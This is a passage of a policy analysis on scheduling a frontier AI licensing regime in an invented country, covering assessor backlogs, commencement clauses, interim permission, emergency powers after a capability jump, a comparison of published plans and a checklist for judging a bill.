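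A company that is partway through a training run when the licence duty begins is in the most awkward position. Suppose it starts training in month 20 and expects to finish in month 26. It can't have a finished model assessed before the duty begins, and stopping the run would waste chip time. Avin's *AI Regulation*, an early blueprint for domestic rules, proposes that developers submit saved copies of a half-trained model to outside evaluators as they scale it up. The company could apply with such a copy in month 22, and officials could do part of the review before training ends. In month 26, its own named staff could test the model, but nobody could use it for other work until the company received its licence.

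Further training can also push an older model over the compute threshold after month 24. Its developer should be able to keep selling the earlier version and treat the further-trained one as a new model.

### If the rules are six months late

Suppose the regulator has 60 assessors but finishes its rules in month 18 instead of month 12. If the statute sets the application deadline at month 15, every existing developer misses it because the form doesn't exist yet. The deadline should therefore be three months after applications open, or month 21 in this case. The regulator then clears the backlog in month 27.

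In month 24, ten existing models are still waiting. What happens to them depends on the commencement clause.

| | Fixed date only | Readiness trigger | Fixed date, interim permission extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence duty begins | Month 24 | Month 30 | Month 24 |
| Models running unlawfully if they stay on | 10, the last until month 27 | None | None |
| Existing models running lawfully without a decision after month 24 | None | 10, the last until month 27 | 10, the last until month 27 |
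| New models that can launch without a decision because of the delay | None | About 12 | None |

The readiness trigger in this example starts the licence duty a year after the state auditor certifies the rules. No company breaks the law, but developers can release new models without waiting for approval for six more months. Under the fixed date alone, officials would have to switch off half the country's existing frontier models for up to three months or ignore the violations. They would very probably ignore them, leaving the public protected only on paper.

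Automatically extending interim permission does the least harm. The public waits up to three months for decisions on ten models, but those models have already been in use for two years, and every new model needs a licence from month 24.

Registration, incident reporting and emergency powers apply from month 0 under all three clauses, so nobody is completely unsupervised. Without those measures, all 20 existing models would run unsupervised for at least 21 months, until the first decisions.

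The results are much worse with 30 assessors, because the backlog would last until month 51. Under the fixed date alone, 18 models would be unlawful in month 24. The readiness trigger would also fail, because the duty would begin when the rules were ready in month 30, while 14 models were still waiting. Those models would be unlawful unless interim permission covered them. A readiness test therefore has to cover the number of assessors as well as the rules. Requiring an empty queue would delay the duty until month 51. With automatic extension, ten models would reach the one-year limit in month 36 without a decision, so the regulator would have to defend ten named extensions in public.

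### A capability jump in month 8

In month 8, a developer discovers that its newest model can break into well-defended company networks without human help. The regulator has a head, draft rules and perhaps 20 assessors, but it can't accept applications for another four months.

Officials first have to hear about the discovery, which is not an incident because nothing has gone wrong yet. ARI would make developers report some sudden changes within four business days, but only changes in the automation of AI research. For hacking, each developer's safety framework would set when the developer tells the government. The invented country should instead require developers to report, within days, a sharp rise in any ability that could cause grave harm.

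ARI would let senior officials halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, which would be hard to gather in three days about an unreleased model.

An outside evaluator who already knew the model could help. Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers engage a qualified independent evaluator within six months of enactment, so one should be in place by month 8. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models. Anthropic also suggests that the government could act on an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk instead of its own assessment. That would limit political misuse, but officials would be unable to act if the evaluator missed a risk that an intelligence agency had found.

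The regulator could use the 60-day hold described earlier to examine the model. Ten assessors can put in 1,500 hours in about five weeks. If they find the safeguards adequate, the developer releases the model in month 10 under the interim rules. If they don't, the government has to go to court for a longer order, because it can't yet refuse a licence.

The jump may also delay the rest of the schedule. If officials spend three extra months rewriting their tests, applications open in month 15 and the regulator clears the backlog in month 24, leaving no slack. If the new tests also raise each review to 2,000 hours, even 60 assessors need until month 28 to clear it, and eight models are on interim permission when the duty begins. It seems better to open applications in month 12 with the existing tests plus one for the new danger, and revise the other tests later.

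If Parliament brought the whole licence duty forward to before month 15, it would only outlaw models that nobody could yet license. From month 15, it could reasonably require licences for new models, which the assessors can assess first, and leave existing models on interim permission.

The jump could also come from a company that the law doesn't cover. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the size thresholds but apparently not lower them, and a change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. An emergency power should therefore depend on what a model can do rather than on its developer's revenue.

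### Published phased plans

Most published plans have phases but few dates. Avin drew a flow chart of the approvals a model would need and the institutions each step depended on. Avin labelled the regulator, the licences and the ban on unlicensed training "Not Started", and auditors and expert testers "In Progress". The United States still has neither a licensing regulator nor such a ban. The chart is useful as a list of parts, but it doesn't put the ban after the licences, so a government could follow it and still impose the ban first, creating a duty that no company could meet.

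*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) sets out three phases. Regulators start with registration and reporting templates, then make developers test and report their models while auditors gain accreditation, and finally introduce licences for the riskiest models. Penalties begin only in the last phase, so companies could ignore the reporting rules for years without penalty. Over 30 companies neglected their EU duties in a single year without being fined. In the invented country, penalties for failing to register apply from the start.

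OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make evaluation before release mandatory once CAISI, the US testing centre, had enough expertise and capacity, but it doesn't say who would decide when that is. If CAISI then missed its deadline for evaluating a model, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. But CAISI could not block a release under OpenAI's plan anyway, so missing an evaluation deadline would matter less than missing a licensing deadline.

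OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state rules on the same risks. As with the FRONTIER Act, state laws could then end before the federal system works, a gap that Khan also warns about. The worked schedule should keep any older rules in force until month 24.

| Plan | Licence for developers? | When the strictest stage begins | If the government is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avin | Yes, for high-risk training | No date | Not covered |
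| Ayobami | Yes, for the riskiest models | Third phase, no date | Not covered |
| OpenAI | No | When CAISI has the capacity | Developer may release the model |
| Anthropic | No, though an agency might block models | Outside evaluation within six months; stronger powers possibly later | Evaluation can go ahead |
| ARI | No | Government examines developers from the outset | Government keeps the work until assessors are ready |

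ARI's order of steps is the closest to the worked schedule, because government staff do all the examinations at first. Khan likewise thinks that with about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster to set up than a private market. But ARI's workload could grow quickly. It has five risk areas, and in its second phase both the government and a private assessor examine each developer in every area. Ten developers would need

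10 × 5 × 2 = 100 examinations

in each round, twice as many as in the first phase. ARI gives no headcount for this, so nobody can tell from the blueprint whether its first phase would take one year or five.

### A checklist for judging a bill

1. Does the licence duty begin after the regulator opens, with enough time in between to decide the first applications?
2. If the form or the standards are late, does the application deadline move too?
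3. Does a company that applied on time keep a lawful status until it gets a decision, and is there a limit on how long that can last?
4. Who certifies that the regulator is ready, and could that person stop the law by refusing to sign?
5. Which duties begin on enactment, and could a company meet them if the government had done nothing?
6. Has anyone worked out the number of assessors from the number of cases, and does the budget pay for them?
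7. In each month, what may a new entrant do, and a company halfway through a training run?
8. Can an official stop a dangerous model before licensing begins, and how soon does a court review the order?
9. Do the old rules stay in force until the new duty applies?
10. May the regulator use what it learned during the start-up gap? The June draft would have stopped governments from regulating a company with information it had shared with the testing centre for the centre's general work.

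A bill that fails the first or third question needs amending before it passes. Most of the other faults are easier to repair afterwards.

Once the law has passed, delays usually show up well before a deadline. These are the signs to look for in the invented country.

| Month | Sign of slippage | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No acting head and no start-up money | Hiring starts late |
| 6 | No draft rules | Final rules miss month 12, or officials cut the consultation short |
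| 9 | Trial run postponed | Nobody knows how long a review takes |
| 12 | Fewer than 40 assessors under contract | Regulator probably misses the 48 it needs in month 15 |
| 16 | Most applications returned as incomplete | Standards are unclear, or officials are buying time |
| 18 | Fewer than seven existing cases decided | Backlog lasts beyond month 24 |

The regulator should have to publish these figures every month, including the number of assessors who have left. If parliament learns in month 9 that hiring is behind, it can still pay for borrowed staff, but by month 20 it can do little except prepare for more interim permissions.
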